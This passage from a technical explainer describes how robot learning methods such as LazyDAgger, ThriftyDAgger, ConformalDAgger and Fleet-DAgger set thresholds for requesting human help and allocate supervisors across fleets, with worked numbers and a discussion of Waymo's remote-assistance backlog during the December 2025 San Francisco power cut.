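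A prediction is also harder to check than a detection, because if the expert takes over and the task succeeds, nobody knows whether the robot would have failed without help. The detection tests avoid this problem by letting the robot continue after the alarm, which is easy in simulation but often unacceptable with a real vehicle.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Reward-DAgger reacts to failures rather than anticipating them. The long window signals a failure only after a sustained lack of progress, so a robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before it calls the expert. They consider this a serious limitation where the stakes are high or recovery is difficult. Their tests could not show how much it matters, because they chose the four detection tasks partly so that the expert could recover from common failures. They suggest adding a world model, a network that predicts the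 consequences of an action, so that the robot could ask for help before taking an action likely to fail.

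## How is the threshold for asking set, and how is rapid switching avoided?

Somebody has to set the threshold at which novelty, risk or lack of progress makes the robot call the expert. Asking too readily wastes the expert's time, while asking too rarely causes the robot to fail. A second threshold determines when the expert gives control back, and it strongly affects how often control switches.

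### What an interruption costs

In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues define supervisor burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

$C$ is the expected number of times per attempt that control passes from the robot to the expert, and $I$ is the average number of actions the expert takes in each intervention. $L$ is the delay from switching to the expert and back, in units of the time one action takes. If the expert has to stop other work, walk over to the robot and figure out what it is doing, $L$ could easily be 30.

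Suppose the expert supplies 20 actions in one attempt, and each intervention takes a fixed 30 units of time plus one unit per action. Ten interventions of two actions each take 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 units, while two interventions of ten actions each take 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 units and give the robot the same 20 labels.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used an equivalent formula earlier, counting switches in both directions, with $L$ as the delay of a single switch.

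The formula leaves out time spent watching, so a human-gated method can have a low calculated burden even though the expert must watch constantly and can do nothing else. It also treats the delay only as lost time. The LazyDAgger paper assumes that the task can pause while control switches between the robot and the expert, which is reasonable for a gripper above a table but not for a car in traffic.

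### Why one threshold makes control flicker

Suppose the expert has control whenever the estimated risk is above 0.30, and the robot has control otherwise. Over ten steps the risk is

0.28, 0.31, 0.29, 0.32, 0.28, 0.33, 0.26, 0.21, 0.14, 0.12.

The expert acts in steps 2, 4 and 6, making three interventions of one action each. The situation hardly changes between these steps, but the estimate fluctuates around the threshold, so each intervention ends before the expert has moved the robot anywhere safer.

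Suppose control returns to the robot only after the risk falls below 0.15. The expert then acts from step 2 through step 9, and the robot resumes in step 10. (The expert's actions would change the later risks, but the example keeps them fixed.) With a delay of 10, the burden falls from 3 × (10 + 1) = 33 to 10 + 8 = 18. But the expert supplies eight actions instead of three, so the second threshold saves time only if the delay is longer than 2.5 actions.

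Engineers call the gap between two such thresholds a hysteresis band. Thermostats use one to stop the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

### How LazyDAgger works

LazyDAgger adds this idea to SafeDAgger, the method whose classifier predicts whether the learner and expert would disagree.

1. The classifier calls the expert when it predicts an action discrepancy above a threshold $\beta_H$.
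2. While the expert is in control, the system compares each expert action with the one the policy would have taken. This gives the true discrepancy, so the system no longer needs the classifier's prediction.
3. Control returns to the robot when the true discrepancy falls below a stricter threshold, $\beta_R$.
4. During the intervention, the system adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot executes them, but stores the original actions as labels.

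SafeDAgger uses its classifier to decide both when the expert takes over and when the learner resumes control, so a wrong prediction can end an intervention after a single action. Step 2 removes this source of error.

The noise in LazyDAgger works much as it does in DART. A request suggests that the policy is weak near the current state, so the noise moves the robot through nearby states and the expert labels more of them. Noise also makes the robot respond less predictably to a human operator, but every LazyDAgger test with noise used a programmed expert.

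### LazyDAgger in simulation

Hoque and colleagues first tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking or running bodies (HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant). The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner began with 4,000 expert examples and then practised for 10 or 15 rounds of 5,000 steps, with three training runs per method.

LazyDAgger made 79% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% fewer on Walker2D and 46% fewer on Ant, an average reduction of 60%. Its policies did at least as well as those from SafeDAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning, and it needed 88% fewer expert actions than DAgger. On Ant, SafeDAgger used far fewer expert actions than LazyDAgger but learned a worse policy.

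Whether fewer switches lower the expert's burden depends on how long each switch takes. LazyDAgger had the lower burden on HalfCheetah for any delay, but on Walker2D and Ant it did so only if a single switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively. At 20 actions a second, 7.6 actions last less than half a second, so LazyDAgger would almost certainly be the better choice for a human expert.

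Removing the noise made the policies worse on all three tasks. Letting the classifier decide when to return control made them worse on two tasks and made little difference on Walker2D. The evidence for the stricter return threshold itself is weaker. When Hoque and colleagues varied both thresholds, performance and burden depended less on $\beta_R$ than on $\beta_H$.

### Folding cloth with a real robot

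After a cloth-smoothing test in simulation, Hoque and colleagues ran a test on a real ABB YuMi robot with a human supervisor. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. It learned from 20 demonstrations, and the supervisor helped by clicking where to grip the cloth and dragging to show where to pull it. Each method had ten trials of up to 15 actions.

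| Gate | Successful trials | Context switches, all trials | Human actions, all trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

LazyDAgger again made 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger's interventions averaged only 1.3 actions, compared with about 4 for LazyDAgger, and half of its trials reached the action limit while the robot was still making slow progress. Ten trials per method is a small sample, but if the gates were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

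This experiment is often hard to interpret because it left out most of what distinguishes LazyDAgger. The policy didn't learn from the interventions, no noise was injected, and the appendix gives $\beta_R = \beta_H$, so there was no hysteresis band. The improvement must therefore have come from using the true discrepancy to decide when to return control. Anyone building a gate can copy that feature with little extra effort, since the expert's action is already available during an intervention.

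Both gates used the same kind of classifier to decide when the robot should ask for help. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't ask for help despite a large true discrepancy. Better rules for returning control can't fix these failures.

Choosing the thresholds also took trial and error. Hoque and colleagues recommend starting with SafeDAgger's rule, which marks about 20% of the initial examples unsafe, then raising $\beta_H$ and lowering $\beta_R$ until the balance looks right. Every change requires another training run with the expert, and they acknowledge that this creates an unnecessary burden.

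### Learning the threshold from human takeovers

HG-DAgger logs the policy's doubt, measured as ensemble disagreement, each time the human takes over. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold τ to the average of the last quarter of these values. With 40 takeovers, it would be the average of the last ten. The earlier values come from weaker versions of the policy and are less relevant to the finished one.

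The threshold τ was tested by starting the finished policy in simulated driving situations where its doubt was below or above τ. When doubt started below τ, the car had 0.607 collisions and 0.607 road departures per kilometre. When it started above τ, the car had 7.533 collisions and 12.092 departures per kilometre, about 12 and 20 times as many. The departures also lasted longer, 3.7 seconds on average compared with 1.6.

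Part of this difference may come from very easy distinctions. The starting positions covered a 12-metre width, but the road had only two 3-metre lanes, so some positions were probably already off the road. However, in a separate test on 40 random obstacle layouts, Kelly and colleagues used doubt to separate free road from obstacles and the area off the road, and τ was close to the best possible threshold on every measure they examined.

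The threshold τ, the average doubt at recent takeovers, was not used to control a gate. A gate that used it would leave the learner in control in some situations where the expert thought it necessary to step in. If the last four takeovers happened at doubts of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, τ would be 0.04, and the gate would not have asked for help at the first two. The takeover records also don't include doubt during ordinary driving, so they can't be used to estimate how many unnecessary requests a given threshold would cause.

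### Fixing how often the robot asks

ThriftyDAgger lets the user choose α, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help. The novelty threshold is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of novelty over the states the robot has visited, and the risk threshold is the same quantile of risk. With α = 1% and 10,000 past states, about 100 exceed each threshold. The system recalculates the thresholds after every attempt, so nobody has to tune them by hand.

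Control returns to the robot when two conditions hold:

$$\|\pi_N(s)-\pi_H(s)\|^2 < \delta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Risk}(s,\pi_N(s)) < \beta_r.$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the average discrepancy in states where the expert has acted, and $\beta_r$ is the median of past risks. The first condition checks that the robot is in a familiar state, where the risk estimate should be reliable. The second creates a wide hysteresis band, since the robot asks for help when its risk is in the top 1% but regains control only when its risk is in the lower half.

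Using the full budget for each trigger can double the number of requests. With a 1% budget, the robot asks in 1% of states if the most novel states are also the riskiest, and in 2% if the two groups don't overlap. In the simulated ring-and-peg task with α = 1%, Hoque and colleagues measured 1.15% novelty switches and 0.79% risk switches, and describe both as approximately within the budget. Their gate needs the risk test only in states that are not already novel, so the two figures appear to count different switches, for a total of 1.94%. Giving each trigger a budget of α/2 would keep the total within α, at least on the past states used to set the thresholds.

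The training totals in the same paper give a somewhat lower rate. The robot made 84 requests in 10,000 steps and was in control for 5,847 of those steps. The requests amount to 1.4% of the steps it controlled, or 0.8% of all steps. Since the quantiles come from states the robot visited, 1.4% is probably the better figure to compare with the budget, and it is still over.

Even an exact request budget would not limit the expert's total time, because it limits $C$ in the burden formula but not $I$. With a "1% budget", the expert was in control for 4,153 of those 10,000 steps (42%), an average of 49 actions per intervention. Hoque and colleagues note that replacing the median with another quantile would change the length of interventions.

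The budget also doesn't depend on how well the robot performs. A policy that almost never fails still has a riskiest 1% of states, and one that fails half the time may need far more help than the budget allows. Setting thresholds from a quantile of past values also doesn't guarantee the future rate of requests for help. If retraining changes the policy, or the robot moves to a new workplace, many more than 1% of its states may exceed the old thresholds until they are recalculated.

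### Fixing how many failures get through

*ASkDAgger* sets the threshold using the robot's success rate. When the robot asks for help, it also shows the expert what it plans to do, and the expert accepts or rejects the plan. Over time this gives a list of uncertainty values, each paired with a verdict. The user can then ask the gate to maintain one of three quantities:

- Sensitivity is the share of bad plans for which the robot asks for help.
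- Specificity is the share of good plans that it carries out without asking.
- The system success rate is the share of all plans that succeed, including those the expert corrects.

Suppose the list contains 100 plans, 20 of them bad. For a sensitivity of 90%, the threshold must be low enough for 18 of the bad plans to exceed it. If 24 good plans also exceed it, the specificity is 56/80, or 70%, and the robot asks for help with 42 plans. Two bad plans go undetected, so the system success rate is 98%, assuming the expert's corrections are always right. A user satisfied with 95% could raise the threshold until five bad plans went undetected, and the robot would ask less often.

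ASkDAgger also makes random requests with a small probability, because if the robot showed its plans only when it was uncertain, the list would contain no information about confident mistakes. These requests take some expert time, but without them ASkDAgger could not estimate how many bad plans fall below the threshold.

The old verdicts are useful only if they still describe the current policy. This is hard to ensure while the policy keeps training, because an update can change how often it fails and how uncertain it is when it fails. The system records when each verdict was made and continually adjusts the threshold, but it needs enough recent verdicts to keep the threshold current.

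Accepted plans also become training examples, so the expert doesn't have to demonstrate those actions. If a plan is wrong for the current instruction but right for another, such as picking up the blue block instead of the red one, the expert can relabel it with the instruction it fits. Reviewing plans saves effort when the robot chooses whole skills, such as where and at what angle to grasp an object. It doesn't suit a policy that outputs a steering angle 30 times a second, because nobody could check the plans that quickly.

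### Conformal thresholds during a task

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use past errors to build a range or set of answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) use it to adjust the robot's uncertainty during a task.

Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a range around each action the robot proposes. When the expert supplies an action, the system checks whether it falls inside the range. In simplified form, with the same width $q$ on both sides, the update is

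$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's action is outside the range and 0 otherwise. α is now the target share of expert actions outside the range, η is a step size, and $p_t$ is the probability of getting a label at step $t$. If no label arrives, $q$ stays the same.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, if the expert labels every step, each miss widens the range by 0.09 and each hit narrows it by 0.01, so the width is stable when one action in ten falls outside the range. If labels arrive at only one step in ten, each change is ten times as large to make up for the missing labels.

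The method guarantees that the long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of states and actions. Unlike most conformal methods, it doesn't require the data to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution, so the guarantee still holds when the learner changes between rounds or the expert changes strategy.

The guarantee is much less useful over a short task, however. If errors can't exceed 1 and the step size is constant, the published bound on the difference between the actual miss rate and α becomes

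$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/p}{T}.$$

With η = 0.1 and a label at one step in ten, the bound is 20/T. After 100 steps it is 0.2, so a method aiming for a 10% miss rate could miss 30% of the time. The bound takes 2,000 steps to fall to 0.01, but ConformalDAgger resets the range at the start of each attempt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work over finite periods, and they rely on experiments to show that the method is useful. The bound also makes sense only as an average over which steps get labels, because the range can't adjust to errors that nobody labels.

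The method requires a known, nonzero probability of receiving a label at each step. If a robot gets labels only when it asks, that probability is zero whenever the robot is confident enough not to ask. ConformalDAgger avoids this problem by assuming that the human sometimes intervenes unprompted, which requires someone to watch the robot.

The method also still requires choosing a threshold, because the robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds a separate limit. The guarantee covers only how often the range contains the expert's action, not the share of failures that the robot will precede with a request for help.

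ConformalDAgger can detect changes that the training data don't reveal. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to wipe a line with a straight stroke, and the expert then switched to a zigzag. The line still looked familiar, so ensemble disagreement was unlikely to rise much. ConformalDAgger's range widened as the expert's actions fell outside it. The robot requested more labels and learned the new stroke faster than it did with EnsembleDAgger.

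### Choosing between a question and a takeover

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal prediction to whole plans. The robot samples ten action sequences from its policy. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model (VLM) describes the outcomes in words. The VLM then assigns a probability to each distinct outcome, and to "none of the above", based on how well it fits the user's instruction.

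The threshold comes from 80 calibration tasks for which people marked the correct options at every stage. Each task's score is one minus the lowest probability the VLM gave to any correct option. For a target of 85%, the threshold is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores.

If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If only one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If "left hole" gets 0.55 and "right hole" gets 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks the user which one they want. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a takeover, since the policy apparently can't do the task.

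The robot is guaranteed to keep all the correct options in at least 85% of cases, provided that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that the world model's predictions and the VLM's descriptions are accurate. Even then, 85% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 80 calibration tasks, the true rate for a particular set could easily be anywhere from about 77% to 92%.

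Retraining the learner changes the plans it proposes, so the first assumption no longer holds. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate after retraining. This restores the basis for the guarantee but may require new human labels, and a policy that updated after every attempt would need recalibrating each time.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, human intervention steps made up 6% of the average attempt at putting a cup in a bin with their method, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. For inserting a block into a hole, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. The method's figures include each question to the user as one step but exclude labelling the calibration tasks. After retraining, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time with the cup but less often with the block, which they attribute to the world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact.

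## How can a few people supervise many robots?

The gates described so far rely on an expert being free whenever the robot asks for help. In a warehouse or a taxi fleet, several robots may ask at the same moment, and some have to wait. Human gating doesn't solve this, because nobody can watch a hundred robots closely enough to notice which one is about to fail. A fleet therefore needs a rule for assigning its few supervisors to robots.

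### The allocation problem

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers N robots and M humans, with N much larger than M. The robots all run the same policy, each on its own copy of the task. When a human controls one, the labels join a shared dataset and the retrained policy goes to the whole fleet. Helping one robot therefore also affects how soon the others stop needing help.

Each human can help one robot at a time, either by operating it remotely, which produces labels, or by performing a hard reset, which returns it to a starting position. A robot needs a hard reset if it has violated a constraint, for example by falling over, and it stays idle until a human performs one. A hard reset takes a fixed number of time steps and produces no labels.

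Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation rule by its return on human effort (ROHE). Let $r_i^t$ be the reward robot $i$ earns at step $t$, and $h_t$ the number of humans who are helping a robot at that step. Then

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^t}{1+\sum_{t=0}^{T} h_t}\right].$$

The experiments give a reward of 1 for each completed task and 0 otherwise, and measure human time in hundreds of steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

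Suppose ten robots and two humans complete 60 tasks with 300 steps of help under one rule. The ROHE is 0.2 × 60 / (1 + 3) = 3. If another rule completes 80 tasks with 700 steps of help, its ROHE is 0.2 × 80 / (1 + 7) = 2. A company that earns more from the 20 extra tasks than it pays for the 400 extra steps of help would still prefer the second rule.

The factor M/N turns the totals into averages, so ROHE is roughly the number of successes per robot divided by the help given per human. If a third person joins the first team and never has to help, M/N rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and ROHE from 3 to 4.5, although the fleet does no better and the wage bill is higher. ROHE is therefore more reliable for comparing rules when the staff stays the same than for deciding how many people to employ.

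It also leaves out the switching delay that the supervisor-burden formula includes. Hoque and colleagues assume that a human understands each robot's situation perfectly and can move to another robot instantly.

### Who gets help first

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation rules that differ only in how they score the robots. At every time step, the system does the following:

1. It gives each robot a priority score based on its state and the current policy.
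2. A human who has not yet finished a hard reset, or has not yet served a minimum time in remote control, stays with the same robot.
3. A human who has served the minimum time stays only if the robot still has a high enough priority.
4. The free humans go to the robots with the highest scores among those without help. A robot with a score of zero gets nobody, even if someone is free.

The minimum time prevents the rapid switching that a hysteresis band prevents for a single robot.

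Hoque and colleagues propose a rule, C.U.R., that ranks robots by constraint violation, then uncertainty, then risk. Robots that have violated a constraint come first because they achieve nothing until someone resets them. Robots whose ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold come second. The policy has few examples to imitate in those states, so the expert's labels should be useful. Robots with a high estimated chance of violating a constraint come third. The network that estimates this chance resembles the one ThriftyDAgger uses to estimate risk, but it learns from recorded violations rather than successes.

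Suppose robot A has fallen, B and C have uncertainties of 0.09 and 0.07, above the threshold of 0.05, and D has an estimated 0.8 risk of a violation, above the threshold of 0.5. If there are two humans, one resets A and the other takes control of B. When the reset ends, the first human moves to C. D still waits, so this order puts learning ahead of preventing the next fall.

For an initial period, C.U.R. gives fallen robots no priority. The policy is still so weak that a robot set upright would soon fall again, and the humans' time is better spent on labels that improve the policy for every robot. In the example, they would help B and C and leave A where it is. In the simulations, this period lasted for the first 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, depending on the task.

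### A hundred simulated robots

Hoque and colleagues tested the rules on three simulated tasks with 100 robots and 10 "humans", which were policies trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks were walking with a humanoid, walking with a four-legged robot called ANYmal, and turning a cube in a robot hand without dropping it. Each fleet started with a policy cloned from 5,000 expert labels. Remote control lasted at least five steps, and a hard reset took five.

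One baseline gave the robots resets but no remote control, with extra demonstrations to make up for the missing labels. Another assigned priorities at random and used about as much human time as C.U.R. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger put uncertain robots first and fallen ones second. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger, which ran only on the hand task, combined novelty and the risk of failing at the task into the single score needed to rank robots.

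C.U.R. completed each of the three tasks more times during training than any baseline did, and it had the highest ROHE. Hoque and colleagues report a gain of up to 8.8 times, but they don't say in the text which task or baseline this figure comes from. It may well come from a comparison with a weak baseline, so it is weak evidence of how far C.U.R. was ahead of the strongest one.

The table shows how the trained policies performed in a later test without further remote control. It gives the number of tasks 100 robots completed in 10,000 steps, averaged over three training runs, with the number of hard resets in brackets.

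| Allocation during training | Humanoid | ANYmal | Robot hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resets only | 0 (11,925) | 33 (1,134) | 70 (523) |
| Random | 746 (340) | 207 (232) | 7,360 (2,954) |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 (570) | 257 (109) | 3,032 (1,765) |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 (1,398) |
| C.U.R. | 771 (289) | 257 (64) | 6,033 (2,344) |
| The expert itself | 894 (115) | 293 (1) | 21,609 (1,202) |

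Random allocation did surprisingly well. On the humanoid task its policy was about as good as C.U.R.'s, given the variation between runs, and on the hand task it completed 22% more tasks. Most of the improvement over the resets-only baseline seems to come from labelling states that the learner reaches, whichever robot they come from. C.U.R. has a clearer advantage in running the fleet during training, because it keeps robots from sitting idle for long.

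Adding humans helped only up to a point. On the walking tasks, fleets with 25 and 50 humans completed almost the same number of tasks, and 10 humans gave the highest ROHE. With only one human, robots fell faster than that person could reset them, so the person did nothing but resets. ROHE was higher with a minimum intervention time of 5 steps than with 1 step, which returned control to the robot too early, or with 20 or more, which kept the human longer than necessary. The simulated experts needed no time to take in a new scene, so the best minimum for a person is probably longer.

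### Four arms and two people

The physical test used four arms on two ABB YuMi robots half a mile apart. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target, using an overhead image to choose one of four pushes. Two members of the research team supervised the arms over the Internet, pressing a key to select a push. A hard reset meant moving the cube back by hand. Each method had three runs of 250 steps. *SOP*, a later fleet system covered below, describes Fleet-DAgger as limited to simulation, which overlooks this test.

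C.U.R. again had the best ROHE and the most successes, with fewer resets and less idle time, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that risk is harder to estimate from images than from the exact states available in simulation. They also suspect that uncertainty was a worse guide because people vary in which of several equally good pushes they choose, the same problem an ensemble has at a fork. The test also had one human for every two arms, while Fleet-DAgger is meant for fleets with far fewer people per robot.

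### Later fleets

Swamy and colleagues (2020) developed an early method for real operators. It learned which robot a person would want to help by observing that person supervise four robots, then used those predictions to help them supervise 12. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, which the next section covers, one person supervised three simulated robots. Huihan Liu and colleagues later extended fleet learning to several tasks at once in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024). Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) object in *ARMADA* that the failure detection in such systems requires failures to be collected in advance.

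ARMADA's own gate compares the whole attempt so far with every expert demonstration by matching the policy's internal features over time. The score is the distance to the closest demonstration, and the gate requests help when this score is higher than nearly all those from successful attempts. Requests go into a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest one. This is simpler than Fleet-DAgger's ranking, but a robot with an urgent problem has to wait behind earlier requests.

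ARMADA also rewinds the robot while a person resets the scene, for example after the marbles it was meant to pour have scattered across the table. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to do the resetting.

ARMADA's detector averaged nearly 95% balanced accuracy over four real tasks. In a separate comparison, it reached about 95% for pouring marbles but only 80% for hanging up a mug. After two rounds of retraining, success rates rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, a method that needs a full-time human observer. Yu and colleagues advertise this ratio of improvements as a more than fourfold increase in success rate. The share of human control fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA needed more help at the start.

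Three robots then folded towels at the same time in 20-minute sessions. These sessions produced more than twice as many human corrections as sessions with one robot, and the resulting policy performed better in a new setting. But the three robots worked among three different sets of distracting objects, while the single robot saw only one, so variety may explain part of the gain. Yu and colleagues also treat a busier operator as an advantage because more time in control means more training data, whereas ROHE penalizes that time.

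*SOP* (2026) uses a larger fleet of real robots but lets humans decide when to intervene. Ten two-armed robots shared one VLA. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. All ten sent their attempts and any human corrections to a central computer, which continually retrained the model. Updates usually reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switched to the new version between attempts. After three hours, success rates were 94%, 96% and 98% on the three groups of tasks.

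Another experiment varied the number of robots restocking groceries. The last column below is the time needed to reach 80% success multiplied by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although *SOP* calls this speed-up near-linear. If each robot needs its own observer, four robots reach 80% sooner but use 65% more human time. Human gating doesn't let a few people supervise many robots.

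### Why an average staffing ratio fails

Suppose a firm runs 100 robots, each robot asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a person three minutes. That is 300 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep five people constantly busy. To leave some slack, the firm employs eight, or one for every 12.5 robots. If requests arrive independently, rather than many at once for the same reason, and their lengths vary randomly around three minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 10 seconds.

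Now suppose a change affects the whole fleet, and each robot asks for help after every 10 minutes of work. Each request takes a person 3 minutes, so eight people can answer 8/3, or about 2.7, requests a minute. With 100 robots, each robot gets help only once every 37.5 minutes. It works for 10 of those minutes, receives help for 3, and waits for the other 24.5. At any moment, about 65 of the 100 robots are waiting.

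Doubling the staff to 16 cuts the wait to just under 6 minutes, but about 31 robots are still waiting at any time. The work would keep 23 people constantly busy, nearly three times the normal staff. A priority rule can put the most urgent robots first, but it can't eliminate the queue.

Fleet-DAgger treats the robots as independent, which hides part of the problem. This assumption is less realistic because the robots share a policy. If the policy is uncertain about some unusual situation, every robot that encounters it is likely to ask for help.

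### Advice to robotaxis

Robotaxis are the best-documented commercial case, though the people who help them don't necessarily take control. Hoque and colleagues list Waymo among the companies whose robots hand over control to remote humans, but Waymo denies this. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that its remote assistance agents answer specific questions from the car's automated driving system, which can accept or reject their advice, and that they don't continuously monitor any vehicle. As in a robot-gated method, the car decides when to request help, but the request is closer to a question than to a takeover request.

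In remote driving, a distant person controls the steering and speed. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it has not used remote driving in its US road operations. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done this only in training.

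Delay is one reason the difference matters. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for agents abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, and about twice as far before it could receive a response to its camera images. The same delay makes almost no difference when an agent is telling a stopped car whether a road is closed. A long queue for help is still a problem, because the waiting car may be blocking the road.

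On 17 February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The ratio for active cars is lower because not every vehicle is on the road at once. The 70 agents include a US team that handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent for confirmation before crossing. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, which delayed some responses and added to congestion. Waymo eventually suspended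 service in the area and told cars to pull over before bringing them back in stages.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said the cars had coped with the early part of the power outage, The Voice of San Francisco reports. As the outage continued into the evening, the cars made more requests and overloaded the system, and slow responses left some of them stopped at intersections.

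Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two stops per car. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases when someone had to retrieve a car in person, about 4% of the stops.

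A separate queue formed on the telephone line for emergency services, where one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The public accounts don't show how much of this came from the backlog of confirmation requests, since traffic jams and slow communication with the city also contributed.

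The order in which agents answer requests can matter more on a street than in a laboratory. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the oldest request may achieve nothing if that car is stuck behind another, so agents need to know which car to free first. ARMADA's queue does not contain this information, and neither do Fleet-DAgger's scores, which rate each robot separately.

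At the hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that the company couldn't say how many people it had added. The February figure of 70 agents doesn't show how many were working on the evening of the power cut.

Waymo is also reducing the number of requests its cars make. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. The cars will receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the 100-robot example, if the robots worked for 40 minutes between requests instead of 10, they would need only about seven people, so the original eight could handle the work. But each request the cars no longer make also removes a human check, so the change is worthwhile only if the cars can judge dark signals reliably on their own.

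## How much expert time do these methods save on real tasks?

Most tests of robot-gated methods count labels or requests, and few record how long the expert was busy. Hoque and colleagues recorded all three when they tested ThriftyDAgger, which calls the expert when novelty or risk is high. They used two simulated tasks, a real surgical robot, and ten volunteers who did other work until a robot called them.

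### Rings and blocks in simulation

In the main simulated task, a robot arm picked up a ring and threaded it over a peg. A person made corrections with a keyboard, and the simulation paused until they pressed a key. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations (2,687 labels) and then ran for 10,000 steps, including the steps the person controlled. Behaviour cloning was trained on 45 demonstrations and no corrections. A supplementary test used much the same procedure for block stacking.

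The table gives the number of successes in 100 unaided attempts after training. The count of human actions includes those supplied during practice but not the opening demonstrations.

| Method | Ring: successes | Ring: interventions | Ring: human actions | Blocks: successes | Blocks: interventions | Blocks: human actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – | 5 | – | – |
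| SafeDAgger | 24 | 334 | 1,540 | 3 | 574 | 2,710 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 82 | 996 | 40 | 85 | 1,263 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 124 | 1,705 | 56 | 201 | 2,858 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 84 | 4,153 | 52 | 153 | 4,196 |

ThriftyDAgger's finished ring policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger's and 48 for LazyDAgger's. It was very probably better than the others, because two equally good policies would produce a gap as large as 73 to 57 only about 2% of the time, and one as large as 73 to 48 less than 0.1% of the time. The difference between 57 and 48 is too small to tell whether HG-DAgger's policy was better than LazyDAgger's.

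These calculations account only for chance variation in the final tests. The published totals match a single training run of 10,000 steps per method, so the methods might have ranked differently in a second run or with another person at the keyboard.

ThriftyDAgger's ring policy also learned from more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger's. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the gate's requests were as informative as the interventions a knowledgeable human chose, but the extra labels could explain the result just as well. More labels don't always produce a better policy, though. SafeDAgger collected more than LazyDAgger, and its policy succeeded half as often. In the block task, ThriftyDAgger again used far more human actions than HG-DAgger, and its policy was no better.

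### A cable and a surgical robot

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy's only input was small colour images of the workspace. It was trained first on 25 demonstrations, then over 1,500 steps on the robot with either ThriftyDAgger or HG-DAgger.

ThriftyDAgger's policy then completed 12 of 15 unaided attempts and HG-DAgger's completed 10. With so few attempts, two equally good policies would differ by at least two completions about two-thirds of the time. Behaviour cloning completed none, so the corrections clearly helped, although behaviour cloning had only the original 25 demonstrations to learn from.

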